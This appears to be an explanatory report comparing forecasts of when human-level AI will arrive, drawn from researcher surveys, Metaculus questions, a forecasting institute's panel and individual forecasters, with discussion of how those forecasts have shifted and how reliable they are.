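These forecasts are for different events, none of which exactly matches human-level AI. Each date is the year by which the group gave the event a 50% chance of happening, though the institute's panellists gave theirs on the assumption that it would happen before 2100.

| Forecasters | Event | Earlier date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts surveys | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 (in 2016) | 2042 (in 2024) |
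| The same surveys | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 (in 2016) | 2098 (in 2024) |
| 49 researchers asked twice | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2062 (in 2016) | 2076 (in 2019) |
| Metaculus, easier question | One system passes several tests, including a college entrance exam and a video game | 2055 (at the start) | August 2028 (in July 2026) |
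| Metaculus, harder question | One system answers expert questions, passes programming interviews and assembles Lego | About 2040 (in 2020) | October 2032 (in July 2026) |
| Institute's panel, experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | – | 2050 (in spring 2026) |
| Institute's panel, superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | – | 2047 (in spring 2026) |
| Eli Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | 2027 (in November 2026) |

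The 2026 dates for Metaculus come from the site's list of questions. Both questions also require the system to pass a Turing test. Lifland's earlier date comes from a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Almost every date moved earlier. The exception is the 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Zhang and colleagues recontacted them and found a shift of 14 years toward later dates, though with so few people it could be chance. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five kinds of forecaster and also finds that every group had shortened its estimates, but none seemed especially reliable.

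The institute's panel looks like an outlier partly because its definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also do at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms 90 per cent of colleagues. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Someone who gave exactly those answers would see only a 40 per cent chance of agreement by 2050. The same expert's 75 per cent date, under the same assumption, is 2065, which implies a 60 per cent chance overall by then. The overall chance would therefore reach one half between 2050 and 2065.

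Even this careful panel had trouble with wording. In an earlier round, the institute asked what share of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. That differs from asking how likely each outcome is, since someone who thinks rapid progress has a 30 per cent chance may reasonably expect almost nobody to choose it. Readers objected to how the institute had presented the answers, and comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute for revising the post and the report.

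### Short-range and long-range forecasts

Since 2019, forecasts of benchmark scores a year or two ahead have more often been too low than too high, with exceptions such as the group that overshot in 2025. There is therefore some reason to expect actual scores to be higher than a new forecast predicts. For milestones a few years away, Levermore's comparison suggests that forecasts need roughly no adjustment, since making the researchers' predicted waits even a fifth longer or shorter worsened their score.

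Hardly any forecasts of human-level AI made since 2016 have come due, so they have no such record. They can be checked only for consistency and stability, and they do poorly on both. The researchers' dates differed by decades depending on how the question was worded. On Metaculus, the date for the easier question fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, rose by about 15 years, and then dropped sharply in spring 2022. Asterisk could find little reason for the rise. An explicit model did somewhat better. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when someone would pay for it. Her median was 2052, and two years later she moved it to 2040.

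Skill at short-range forecasting might carry over to long-range forecasting, but Levermore found no evidence either way. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but pointed out that the two need not go together. A good record of forecasting benchmarks cannot settle disagreements about when human-level AI will arrive, because two people can expect the same scores next year and still differ by decades if only one of them thinks the tests measure most of what matters.

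The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has a much earlier date than the others, but it may be hard to tell whether it has come true. That depends on whether a company would choose its AI systems over its human researchers, and no company is likely to face that choice in public.
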